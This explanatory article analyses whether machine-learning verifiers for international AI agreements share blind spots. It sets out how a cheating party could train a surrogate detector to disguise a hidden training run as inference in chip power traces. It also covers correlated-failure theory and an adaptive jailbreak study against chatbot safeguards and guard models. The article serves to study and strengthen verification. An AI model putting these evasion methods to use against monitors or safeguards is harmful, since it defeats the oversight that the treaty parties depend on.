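# Do machine-learning verifiers fail together? Adversarial transfer and the case for diverse verifiers

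## Machine-learning verifiers and the assumption that they fail separately

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep its rules. States verify nuclear weapons agreements with inspectors, satellites and seismographs. No comparable system exists yet for artificial intelligence (AI), but several research groups have proposed designs, reasoning that rival governments will limit their own AI programmes only if they can check each other's. Some of these designs rely on machine-learning models, which are trained on examples, to judge the evidence. Because such models make mistakes, a careful regime would use several, built by different parties, so that a cheat who fools one might be caught by another. How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistake.

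*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from computer security. The Prover is the party whose AI work is being checked, and it tries to show that it complies, whether or not it does. The Verifier is the party that checks. A Prover can be a company or a whole government, and a Verifier can be a rival government (as when the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other) or a third party like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A verifier, in lowercase, is any tool the Verifier uses. A learned verifier is one whose verdict comes from a model trained on data.

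### What there is to check

An AI model is a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its task well. For the biggest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips and several months. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. A Verifier may want to check the Prover's account of how it trained a model, the resulting weights, or what the chips are currently doing.

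To support its account of a training run, the Prover gives the Verifier its code, its data and snapshots of the weights saved during training. The Verifier then re-runs randomly chosen segments to check whether they produce the declared results. A Prover could defeat this check with code that looks like training but copies in weights that the Prover computed elsewhere and hid in the data. Baker and colleagues suggest, among other defences, that a capable AI model act as a learned verifier by reading the Prover's code and flagging such tricks.

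The weights need checking because a model can carry a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears, so it can pass its safety tests and misbehave afterwards. The Verifier could train a classifier on the weights of a few thousand small networks, half of them with a planted backdoor, then use it to predict whether a new network has one.

Verifiers for running chips try to classify each chip's workload as training, inference, or something other than AI. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current probe on a single NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip, and sorted five-second recordings of its power draw into those classes, with 97% accuracy on AI models that were new to the classifier. Training was identifiable mostly from the optimizer update, when the chip rewrites the weights in each training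 step. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) treats a classifier that learns from labelled examples of training as the default approach. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that many proposals for governing computing power implicitly assume that someone can reliably tell when a developer is training. Some detection tools don't use machine learning. For example, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use a signal-tracking algorithm to follow the rhythm of training steps in a whole facility's power supply.

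### How a cheat prepares an input

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, a classifier labels a photograph "cat". Anyone who has the classifier's weights can compute, for every pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or slightly darker would lower the score for "cat". Shifting every pixel in the direction that lowers the score, by too little for a person to notice, changes the label to "toaster".

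An attacker who does not have the classifier's weights can train a different classifier, called a surrogate, on similar photographs. The attacker then alters the cat photograph to fool the surrogate and submits the result to the real target. The target often misclassifies the picture too, even though its weights are different. This is called transfer, and the transfer rate is the share of inputs made on one model that also fool a second. If 40 of 100 pictures made on the surrogate also fool the target, the rate is 40%.

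In theory, the same steps work against a detector that reads a chip's power draw. Suppose a Prover wants to pass off a secret training run as inference. It buys the same chip and probe, records many examples of training and inference, and fits its own detector as the surrogate. It then rearranges the training program, for instance by changing when the optimizer updates happen and how long they last, until the surrogate classifies it as inference. When the Prover runs that program under the Verifier's meter, the resulting power trace is an evasion input, meaning anything a Prover shapes so that a verifier wrongly returns "compliant". In other settings, the evasion input might be a file of weights or a falsified training record.

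The analogy with the cat is imperfect. An attacker can edit pixels directly, but a Prover can only change the program and accept whatever current the chip then draws. The program must also still make progress on training. However, the change can be large, because the trace does not have to look the same as before to a human. Because of this threat, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 680 further traces under four strategies for disguising training as inference.

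A state would also have time to practise. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that an attacker can rehearse in secret on replicas of the verification equipment and use only the attacks that have proved reliable. But Cankaya also points out that a covert cheat must get past every layer of defence at every attempt, while the Verifier needs to catch it only once. Much of the argument over transfer is about which of these considerations matters more.

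### Six layers, and the trained models inside them

Baker and colleagues make the most developed case for redundancy. They break verification into four jobs: confirming that the Prover did what it declared, confirming that what it declared obeys the rules, ruling out undeclared work in known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres. They define a layer as a set of similar mechanisms that together do all four. They conclude that states could eventually build six "largely independent" layers, each able, in its full form, to verify compliance on its own.

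| Layer | What it relies on | Where a learned verifier could enter |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Chips that keep and sign records of their own work | Models that inspect declared code and data; AI auditors |
| Network taps | Devices that copy samples of the data passing between chips | Models that compare traffic with the declared workload; AI auditors |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and the like, plus re-running parts of the declared work on trusted chips | Classifiers of power signatures; models that inspect code and data; AI auditors |
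| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Nowhere, by design |
| Interviews of personnel | Staff who contradict the official account | Lie-detection software, which Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepts, hacking | Models that help analysts sift what they collect |

The case for independence is reasonable. A flaw in a chip's security circuitry does not stop an engineer from reporting a violation, and one layer can strengthen another, because a state that wants to sabotage the circuitry needs specialists, any of whom might talk. The group acknowledges that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the parts, and that the on-chip and off-chip layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research advances. It based its conclusion on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and its own analysis, and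 did not measure how often two layers would miss the same violation.

The right-hand column complicates this somewhat, because Baker and colleagues list an AI auditor as an option for all of the technical layers. An AI auditor is an AI agent that devises new tests based on the results of earlier ones. On-chip records, network taps and power meters could have separate hardware and supply chains and still pass their evidence to the same auditor, or to three auditors built on the same underlying model, so the evidence would not be judged independently.

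Baker and colleagues treat simple workload classification, which only determines whether a chip is training, as a supplement because it is too coarse to complete any of the four jobs by itself. The analog-sensor layer includes a finer version, which matches a chip's detailed power signature to a particular declared workload, as one of three ways to check that the Prover can account for all its chip time.

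### The multiplication

Suppose a verifier misses 5% of violations, or 1 in 20. Add a second that also misses 5%, and if the two fail independently, both miss only 1 violation in 400. With a third:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

Three detectors that are each too unreliable to support a treaty can thus form an ensemble (several models whose verdicts the Verifier pools) that misses almost nothing. The ensemble also raises more false alarms, because the calculation assumes that a flag from any one detector is enough to start an inquiry. If each detector raises a false alarm on 1% of innocent workloads, again independently, the three together do so on nearly 3%. The increase matters because Cankaya expects an agreement to collapse quickly if the Verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation.

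The weak point is the assumption that the detectors fail independently. The chance that detectors A, B and C all miss a violation is the chance that A misses it, times the chance that B misses it given that A did, times the chance that C misses it given that A and B both did. Independence means the last two probabilities are still 5%. If the three detectors are copies of one another, those probabilities are 100%, and the ensemble misses 1 in 20 violations, the same as one detector. If B misses half of what A misses, and C misses half of what both miss, the ensemble misses 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 80. That is a hundred times worse than the 1 in 8,000 expected under independence, even though each detector still scores 95% on its own tests.

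The 5% is an average over the violations the builders happened to test, but a cheating Prover can choose its violations and will look for ones that get through. Its success then depends on whether B and C also miss the violations that A misses. Shared failure means that two or more verifiers miss the same violation.

More frequent checking does not fix a blind spot that all the auditing models share. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay that explains Cankaya's design to a general audience, gives a rule for random audits: after *n* audits without a failure, the Verifier can be 95% sure that violations make up less than 3/*n* of the traffic. At that confidence level, 300 clean audits a day would cap violations at 1%. The rule works only if an audit recognises a violation when it samples one. If all the auditing models miss the same disguise, violations that use it will go undetected however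 many audits are run.

### Why each party would build its own

Parties would build separate detectors mainly because they do not trust each other's equipment. According to the same essay, over decades of arms-control talks the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, though each was content to rely on its own domestic chips. Cankaya argues more generally that a party should distrust any processor that its own country did not make, even after inspecting it, and any software that it neither wrote nor can formally verify. The proposed remedy is a sealed room in the Prover's data centre with at least three small computing clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. All receive the same evidence, and no verdict leaves the room until they agree. Cankaya says the scheme works only if the clusters do not have the same vulnerabilities,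 and so asks for separate suppliers and as little common code as possible.

Secrecy is another motive. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details of the tests confidential, because a Prover who knows exactly how a test works can spoof it more easily. A detector that one government trains domestically and never publishes would fit that advice.

States could also choose to share a verifier. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement between the United States and China on declaring large training runs, under which a jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with inventories and other monitoring. If the secretariat relied on a learned verifier, a Prover would have only one model to defeat. Milder cooperation could also make the two countries' verifiers more alike. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written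 by American, Chinese and other researchers, discusses how the two countries might pursue mutually trusted research on verification. Such research would help both sides believe the results, but it might also leave them with the same methods and test data.

Distrust of hardware is a good reason to build detectors separately, and doing so guards against sabotage such as a hidden circuit or a planted line of code. But separately built detectors can share a blind spot even without sabotage. Engineers in two countries, working independently, could record the same commercial chips running the same public AI models, fit similar classifiers, and build detectors that miss the same disguise. They might even use identical training data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that classifying workloads by power draw would hold up easily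 against a state determined to cheat. They think it would be more feasible if the Prover granted temporary access to its code, which would supply correctly labelled examples from the actual site. Every Verifier would then be training on examples from the Prover.

### Four views of what transfer proves

On one view, models trained for the same task pick up the same weaknesses, so three national detectors may be little better than one. Others answer that attacks transfer between models too erratically for a state to risk a secret programme on them, since a single failure would expose it. Some researchers would instead train the members of an ensemble to fail on different inputs. Another argument is that the choice of evidence matters more than the choice of models, because verifiers fail separately when they measure different things, such as power draw, network traffic and the testimony of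 staff.

The disagreement is partly about whether models developed independently still become similar. It is also about whether diversity that engineers train into an ensemble survives an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. Most experiments on transfer use image classifiers, and it is an open question how far their results apply to a Prover hiding a training run, who has to disguise a working program on a real chip.

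## How to measure whether verifiers fail together

The figure of 1 in 80 for three detectors rested on the assumption that each added detector misses half of what the earlier ones missed. A real regime would have to measure that share. Engineers have studied the same problem since the 1980s, because some aircraft and nuclear plants run two or more separately written programs side by side in case one has a bug. Most of their theory applies to learned verifiers. The main difference is that a flight computer has no Prover choosing inputs to make it fail.

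### The chance that both miss

Suppose a Verifier has a long list of cheating strategies and runs two detectors on all of them. For each detector it writes 1 next to a strategy the detector misses and 0 next to one it catches. The average of each column is that detector's miss rate, p1 or p2. Both detectors miss a strategy exactly when the two entries multiply to 1, so the chance that both miss is the average of those products. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two columns rise and fall together:

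P(both miss) = p1·p2 + covariance

The covariance depends on the miss rates as well as on the overlap. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two columns gives the correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the columns are identical. A column of 0s and 1s with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so:

P(both miss) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

With p1 = p2 = 0.05, the product is 0.0025 and the square root is 0.0475. If ρ = 0, the formula gives the same 1 in 400 as before. If ρ = 0.5, the probability that both detectors miss is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 0.02625, or about 1 in 38. That is about ten times as high, but still lower than the miss rate of one detector alone. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies the same formula to chatbot safeguards and notes that a second detector helps whenever it catches anything the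 first lets through, although correlation reduces how much it helps.

The correlation ρ can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. Suppose one detector misses 5% of strategies and another misses 20%, including every strategy the first misses. Adding the second detector to the first catches nothing new, yet ρ is only 0.46. The correlation is therefore hard to interpret without the miss rates.

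A test of 1,000 strategies can tell ρ = 0 from ρ = 0.5, because two independent detectors would both miss two or three of them, while the correlated pair would both miss about 26. Showing that a pair almost never fails together is much harder. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. By the same arithmetic, confirming the rate of 1 in 8,000 expected from three independent detectors would take about 37,000 tests. The 680 disguised traces that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded could support a claim of about 1 in 150 at best. Even that would require each trace to be drawn independently from the strategies a real Prover might use, and the traces came from only four strategies.

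### Why separately built detectors share failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. They considered all the programs that teams might write for a task. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of those programs that fail on x. Later writers call this the difficulty of x.

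Now draw two programs from the population at random. On a particular input, they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of θ(x)², and that splits into two parts:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the rate at which both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any realistic task some inputs are harder than others, so the programs fail together more often than independent programs would. If one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, and the other program faces the same input. This happens even when failure rates are low, because the excess depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs.

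The model also applies to detectors if we replace "input" with "cheating strategy". Suppose that each detector has a 50% chance of missing each of the hardest 10% of strategies and never misses the rest. Each detector misses 5% of strategies on average, so testing it alone would not distinguish it from the detectors in the earlier examples. But two detectors both miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% of random strategies, ten times the 0.25% that independence predicts. A Prover who has learned which strategies are hard will use only those and get past both detectors 25% of the time.

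| Detectors | All miss, if independent | All miss a random strategy | All miss a hard strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.31% | 3.1% |

Adding detectors still lowers the miss rate here, but slowly. Bringing the miss rate on hard strategies down to 1 in 8,000 takes thirteen detectors, when three would be enough if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee got a similar result for software that takes a majority vote among several programs. With the spread of difficulty they thought plausible, a failure rate below one in a billion required 17 programs, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

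The benefit of adding detectors depends on how hard the hardest disguises are to detect. If every design engineers are likely to build misses a disguise, no number of detectors will catch it. Majority voting makes matters worse when most designs miss a disguise. If 60% of possible designs miss it, a single detector misses it 60% of the time and a majority of three about 65% of the time, and this rate approaches 100% as the panel grows. If one flag is enough to start an inquiry, the same disguise gets past all three detectors only 22% of the time.

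Experiments with real programs agree with the theory. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities separately write the same anti-missile program, and ran a million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of them, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and counted 429 joint failures, compared with 115 expected under independence. Even so, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average failure rate roughly tenfold for the students' programs and threefold for the agents'.

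Eckhardt and Lee drew every program from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulties:

P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example above, suppose method B's detectors have a different hard tenth. Each detector still misses 5% on average, but the covariance is −0.0025 and no strategy gets past both.

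Partial overlap is more likely, and it shows the limits of averages. If half of A's hard strategies are also hard for B, the pair misses 1.25% of random strategies, half as many as two detectors of the same kind. Using different methods makes the shared blind spot smaller and so perhaps harder to find, but a Prover who finds it still succeeds 25% of the time, as often as against two detectors of the same kind.

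Littlewood and colleagues know of no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, and they insist that developers measure the dependence between programs. They also warn that a method can be different but worse. If a second detector misses 60% of all strategies, whether hard or easy, its failures are unrelated to the first detector's. But the pair would still miss 3% of random strategies, more than the 2.5% that two similar detectors would miss.

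### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers often sum up a correlated panel as an effective number of independent votes. Suppose n detectors vote and the Verifier averages the votes. If each vote has variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, the average has variance v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With independent votes it would be v/n. The panel's average is therefore as stable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

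independent votes. Three detectors with ρ = 0.5 are worth 1.5 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/ρ, or 2. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used this formula, which goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish, to show that nine language models acting as judges were worth 2.18.

The formula assumes that the detectors have similar miss rates and that all pairs are about equally correlated. It also describes only the stability of an average, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) shows that the same panel has different effective sizes for different purposes. This restriction matters in verification, where a single flag may be enough. In the example with the hard tenth, ρ is 0.47, so thirteen detectors are worth only about 1.9 votes. Yet all thirteen miss the same random strategy only about 1 time in 82,000, while two independent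 detectors with a 5% miss rate would both miss 1 in 400. The effective number can therefore greatly understate the protection from a panel in which any member can raise the alarm. It can also overstate the protection against a Prover who does not choose strategies at random.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could capture how the chance of a shared failure varies from input to input. A list of the strategies that several detectors miss would be more useful to a Verifier than any average, because the Prover will be trying to compile the same list.

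### What counts as the same failure

All these formulas start from columns of 1s and 0s, and it isn't obvious what a row should be. A row could stand for a violation, such as a particular secret training run, or for one specific power trace. The difference matters once the Prover can prepare a fresh disguise for each detector. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that earlier work on chatbot safeguards had tended to confuse. Translated to verification, they are:

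| Quantity | What the test keeps the same | Question for a Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | The behaviour; the attacker prepares a separate input for each defence | Can the Prover hide the same training run from detector A and, with another disguise, from detector B? |
| Same-input failure | The input; every defence sees the same one | Does one power trace get past both A and B? |
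| Stack failure | Nothing; the attacker takes on the defences as a unit | Can a Prover who prepares for both detectors get any disguise past the pair? |

High shared vulnerability doesn't imply same-input failure. A Prover might be able to hide every training run from detector A and, with different disguises, from detector B, while each detector catches all the disguises made for the other. The pair would then stop every one of those traces. Conversely, detectors that always fail on the same inputs can look partly independent when they are attacked separately. Two copies of one detector always miss the same traces, but if the attack depends partly on luck, a Prover who attacks each copy separately will sometimes beat only one of them.

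Neither quantity predicts stack failure. Even if A and B are each easy to beat alone, there may be no disguise that beats both at once. Or there may be one that the Prover finds only by working on both together. The defences can also affect each other, for example if one alters an input before passing it on.

The joint-miss formula depends on how often detectors fail on the same input, which a transfer rate helps estimate. If a Prover makes its evasion inputs against detector A, the chance that both A and B miss is A's miss rate on those inputs times the share of A's misses that B also misses, which is the transfer rate. A transfer rate means little without B's baseline miss rate, because if B misses 40% of all inputs, the transfer rate will be about 40% even if B's failures are unrelated to A's.

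A transfer rate from a surrogate is harder to interpret because it doesn't show whether two detectors miss the same inputs. Suppose 40 of 100 inputs made on the surrogate fool A, and 40 fool B. The number that fool both could be anything from 0 to 40, and would be about 16 if A and B failed independently. So with two published transfer rates of 40%, the detectors might catch all 100 inputs between them, or B might catch nothing that A misses. Finding out requires testing A and B on the same 100 inputs and counting how many fool both. Even that count would not show what a Prover could achieve by preparing against several surrogates at once, or how many distinct attacks would be needed to defeat a whole pool of detectors.

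### A measurement on seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on seven safeguards for a small open language model, Vicuna-7B. The safeguards included a guard model (a second language model that screens requests and answers), text filters, and probes (simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activity). They used an automated adaptive attack to try to get each of 100 harmful requests past each safeguard, in three separate runs. A grader decided whether each resulting answer was harmful.

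To measure shared vulnerability, they needed to know how much agreement the attack alone would produce. They ran the attack repeatedly on the model with no safeguard and compared which requests succeeded each time. The average correlation between runs was 0.620. They could not distinguish the correlation for any of the 21 pairs of safeguards from this baseline. Five pairs had higher correlations, but by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind the 0.620 average differed by up to 0.094.

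The 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, with an average of 0.585. Safeguards can fail together like this without sharing a flaw, because some requests are easier than others to get a model to answer, with or without safeguards, much as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average fell to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the average correlation.

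Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that this doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently. The comparison also had little chance of finding a pair above the benchmark, because even two identical safeguards would barely have stood out. If they were attacked separately, their correlation would match that between repeat runs on one safeguard, which ranged from 0.42 to 0.65 across the seven tested. The result does show that a raw correlation of 0.6 between two safeguards doesn't prove that they share a weakness.

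The same-input test helps explain the pattern. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every safeguard on the same 800 prompts, which the attacks had produced. Four of the seven safeguards let nearly all of them through to the model unchanged. Two had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither had blocked anything. Attacks seemed to transfer almost perfectly among these four safeguards because the safeguards blocked almost nothing. A study of workload detectors could mislead in the same way if its detectors were already useless against disguised training.

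For stack failure, the guard model was so effective that the full set of seven let through only 2% of requests, too few for a useful comparison. With the guard model removed, an attack on the other six together succeeded on 57% of requests. The separate tests had predicted 47%, the share of requests on which each of the six failed when tested alone. The best of the six let through 65% by itself, so combining them cut failures by 8 percentage points, less than half the 18 points predicted.

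Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between the safeguards, but luck in the attack could account for much of it. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests when there was no safeguard. With that rate and the correlation of 0.620, the joint-miss formula gives only about a 67% chance that two runs against the bare model would both succeed. Requiring success in two separate runs therefore lowers the predicted rate by seven points even without safeguards. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested four pairs of safeguards as small stacks, the predictions were too low by a similar amount, seven to nine points. Whatever the cause, combining the results of separate tests made the combined defence look stronger than it was, and a Verifier that tested its detectors one by one could make the same error.

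The numbers don't carry over well to other settings. On a second model, Llama-2, which refuses harmful requests more readily, difficulty explained only 34% of the association, and the correlation between repeat runs varied too much to serve as a benchmark. A second attack method led to the same conclusion about pairs but changed the ranking of the safeguards. The guard model let through 3% of requests under the original attack and 19% under the new one, which used about a thirtieth as many attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that any measure of diversity is specific to a particular combination of defences, attacker and target. Their experiment covered two small chat models and did not include any detectors of hidden training.

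Correlation is also hard to measure between good defences. A safeguard that blocks nearly everything leaves too few failures to compare with another safeguard's, so the method works best on defences too weak to rely on. A workload detector with a 5% miss rate would fail on about five strategies out of 100, and two such detectors with ρ = 0.5 would share two or three of those failures. A couple of chance results either way would greatly change the estimated correlation.

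## The view that models trained for the same task share weaknesses

Separately built detectors may often fail together, because a detector can reliably tell training from inference only by using patterns that differ between the two, and there may not be many of them. Two teams that never communicate would then rely on much the same patterns, including some that a Prover can alter with little effort. A disguise that alters those patterns would get past nearly every detector that engineers are likely to build, which is the bad case in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The Prover could find such a disguise using a surrogate detector, which would have the same weaknesses.

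### The discovery of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely visible alteration could make a deep neural network misread any image they tried. If these alterations depended on accidents of training, such as the network's random starting weights, they should not fool a different network. To test this, the researchers split 60,000 images of handwritten digits in half. They trained two networks with different layouts on the first half and a third network on the second. Then they computed the smallest alterations that fooled one network and showed the altered images to the others.

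| Network shown images altered to fool the first network | Errors, smallest alteration | Errors, enlarged alteration | Errors, random noise as large as the enlarged alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first network itself | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Different layout, same half of the data | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same layout, other half of the data | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The smallest alteration only just moves an image across the first network's boundary between two digits, so it fails on another network whose boundary is slightly further away. Enlarging the alteration moves the image across many of these more distant boundaries too. Between networks trained on different halves of the training data, the enlarged alterations transferred at rates from 22% to 50%, depending on the pair. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the alteration must matter, and the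 networks must have been sensitive to some of the same directions.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the test on handwritten digits beyond neural networks. They added logistic regression (a weighted sum of the pixels), support vector machines (which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side), nearest neighbours (which copy the label of the most similar training images) and decision trees (a sequence of yes-or-no questions about single pixels). They first trained five models of each kind, each on a separate set of 10,000 images. Alterations transferred between logistic regression models more than 94% of the time and between neural networks at least 49% of the time. Transfer was less common within each of the other three kinds, but it still occurred.

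Transfer between different kinds of model was uneven. A decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89% of the altered images, depending on the model used to make them, while a neural network misclassified between 1% and 38%. Images altered to fool logistic regression also fooled the support vector machine 91% of the time and the tree 87% of the time. The result for trees is relevant to workload detection because random forests, which pool the votes of many trees, are often used to classify data such as power traces from summary statistics.

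Images made to fool logistic regression also fooled a majority vote of the five kinds of model up to 44% of the time. Logistic regression was one of the voters, so the attack started with one vote but needed others. Papernot and colleagues did not report how many images fooled all five models, which is the figure a Verifier would want if a single flag is enough to start an inquiry. Their alterations were also large. In the tests within one kind of model, the attack on neural networks changed pixels by 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), roughly three times the enlarged alteration used by Szegedy and colleagues.

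In a separate test, Papernot and colleagues sent 800 queries to commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google and trained surrogate models on the answers. They then made Amazon's classifier mislabel 96% of altered images and Google's 89%. A Verifier can refuse to answer a Prover's queries, but that would not stop the kind of transfer in the earlier tests, where the attacker never queried the target.

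### The gradient-alignment formula

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much of an attack's effect should carry over from one model to another. They use the loss, which measures how wrong a model's answer is, and the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. We can picture the gradient as an arrow that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, with a length equal to the rate of that rise.

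Call the surrogate's gradient s and the target's gradient g. An attacker who can change the input by a total distance ε, and who has only the surrogate, does best to move along s:

step = ε × s / (length of s)

Over a short enough step, the target's loss behaves like a flat slope. The change in its loss is then the step multiplied by g, entry by entry, and summed:

rise in target's loss ≈ ε × (s · g) / (length of s) = ε × (length of g) × cos θ

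where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the attacker had the target itself, the angle would be zero and the rise would be ε times the length of g. The cosine is therefore the share of a direct attack's effect that survives the transfer.

Suppose each detector reads only two statistics of a power trace: how irregularly the power dips, and how much of the time the chip idles. The Prover's surrogate has gradient (3, 4), so raising either statistic makes a training run look more like inference. With ε = 0.5, the Prover's step is (0.3, 0.4). Suppose also that each detector switches its verdict from "training" to "inference" once its loss rises by 1.

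| Detector | Gradient | Length | Cosine with surrogate | Rise in loss | Fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | Yes |
| A | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.96 | 2.4 | Yes |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.48 | No |
| C | (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0 | No |

Detector B has the same weakness as A but is less sensitive to the Prover's change, and a step slightly more than twice as long would fool it too. Detector C treats idling as a sign of training, so the two halves of the change cancel out. Its gradient is perpendicular to the surrogate's, so no step along the surrogate's gradient will fool it as long as the flat-slope approximation holds.

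But C is safe only from a Prover who prepared on the wrong surrogate. If the Prover also has a surrogate like C, it can step in the direction (7, 1), midway between (3, 4) and (4, −3). A step of the same length raises C's loss by 1.77 and A's by 2.19, which fools both. In this approximation, some direction raises both losses unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, though a wider angle requires a longer step. Methods such as *TRS* (2021) train the members of an ensemble to have less similar gradients.

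Random directions often line up by chance in two dimensions, but rarely in high dimensions. The handwritten digit images have 784 pixels, and two random directions in 784 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√784, or 0.036. If the gradients of separately trained models were unrelated, a transferred attack would therefore keep less than 4% of its effect. Chance alignment doesn't explain the high transfer rates on digits.

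Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained surrogates and targets on different images and never queried the targets. More of the direct attack's success carried over when the surrogate's gradients were closer to the target's. Simple surrogates usually worked better than complex ones because their losses varied less between training sets. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. This suggests that a Prover's surrogate wouldn't need to be as sophisticated as the Verifier's detector or trained on as much data.

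Their second test, on Android malware, resembles the Prover's problem more closely because the attacker has to keep a program working. The data came from DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious apps. Each detector took as input a list of yes-or-no features for an app, such as the permissions it requests and the suspicious web addresses it contains. Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 most informative features and set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate apps. They then disguised 1,000 malicious apps by adding up to 30 features to each, never removing any, so that the malware would still work. As with the digits, simpler models made better surrogates, and gradient alignment correlated with transfer.

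Random forests were the exception. On the digits, most surrogates produced small alterations that fooled them. One tree tested whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, so raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the tree's output, and an attack that altered nearly every pixel was likely to cross such a threshold in every tree. On the malware, the forests were much harder to fool because the attack changed only a few features and most trees did not depend on them. It isn't obvious which case a power trace resembles. Delaying the optimizer updates would probably shift many of the trace's statistics at once, as in the digit test, but the Prover could not control each shift separately.

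### How many directions two models share

The formula describes a single best direction, but a Prover that can change only its program may be unable to produce that exact change in the power trace. It therefore matters how many other directions would also work. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted these in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* by looking for alterations at right angles to one another, so that none was a combination of the rest.

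For one pair of simple networks trained on handwritten digits, they found an average of 44 such directions per image that fooled the first network, and 25 of those also fooled the second. A random mixture of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, a design better suited to images, they found 15 directions, of which only 2 transferred. Random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time. On Android malware, they found 42 separate sets of at most ten feature changes that fooled one network, and 22 of those also fooled another.

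The large counts follow from the geometry. A step in a direction with a cosine of 0.15 to the gradient has 15% of the effect of an equal step along the gradient, and up to about 44 (1/0.15²) directions at right angles to one another can have that cosine. An attack strong enough to succeed with 15% of the effect can therefore use any of dozens of directions instead of the gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two models' boundaries. When they moved a digit in the direction that fooled one network, they crossed its boundary after a distance of 1.64 on average, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 away from the first. Their attacks moved images a distance of 5, far enough to cross both. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close in directions unrelated to an attack. This fits the argument that accurate models of the same task end up alike,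 since each has to put its boundary between the same two groups of examples.

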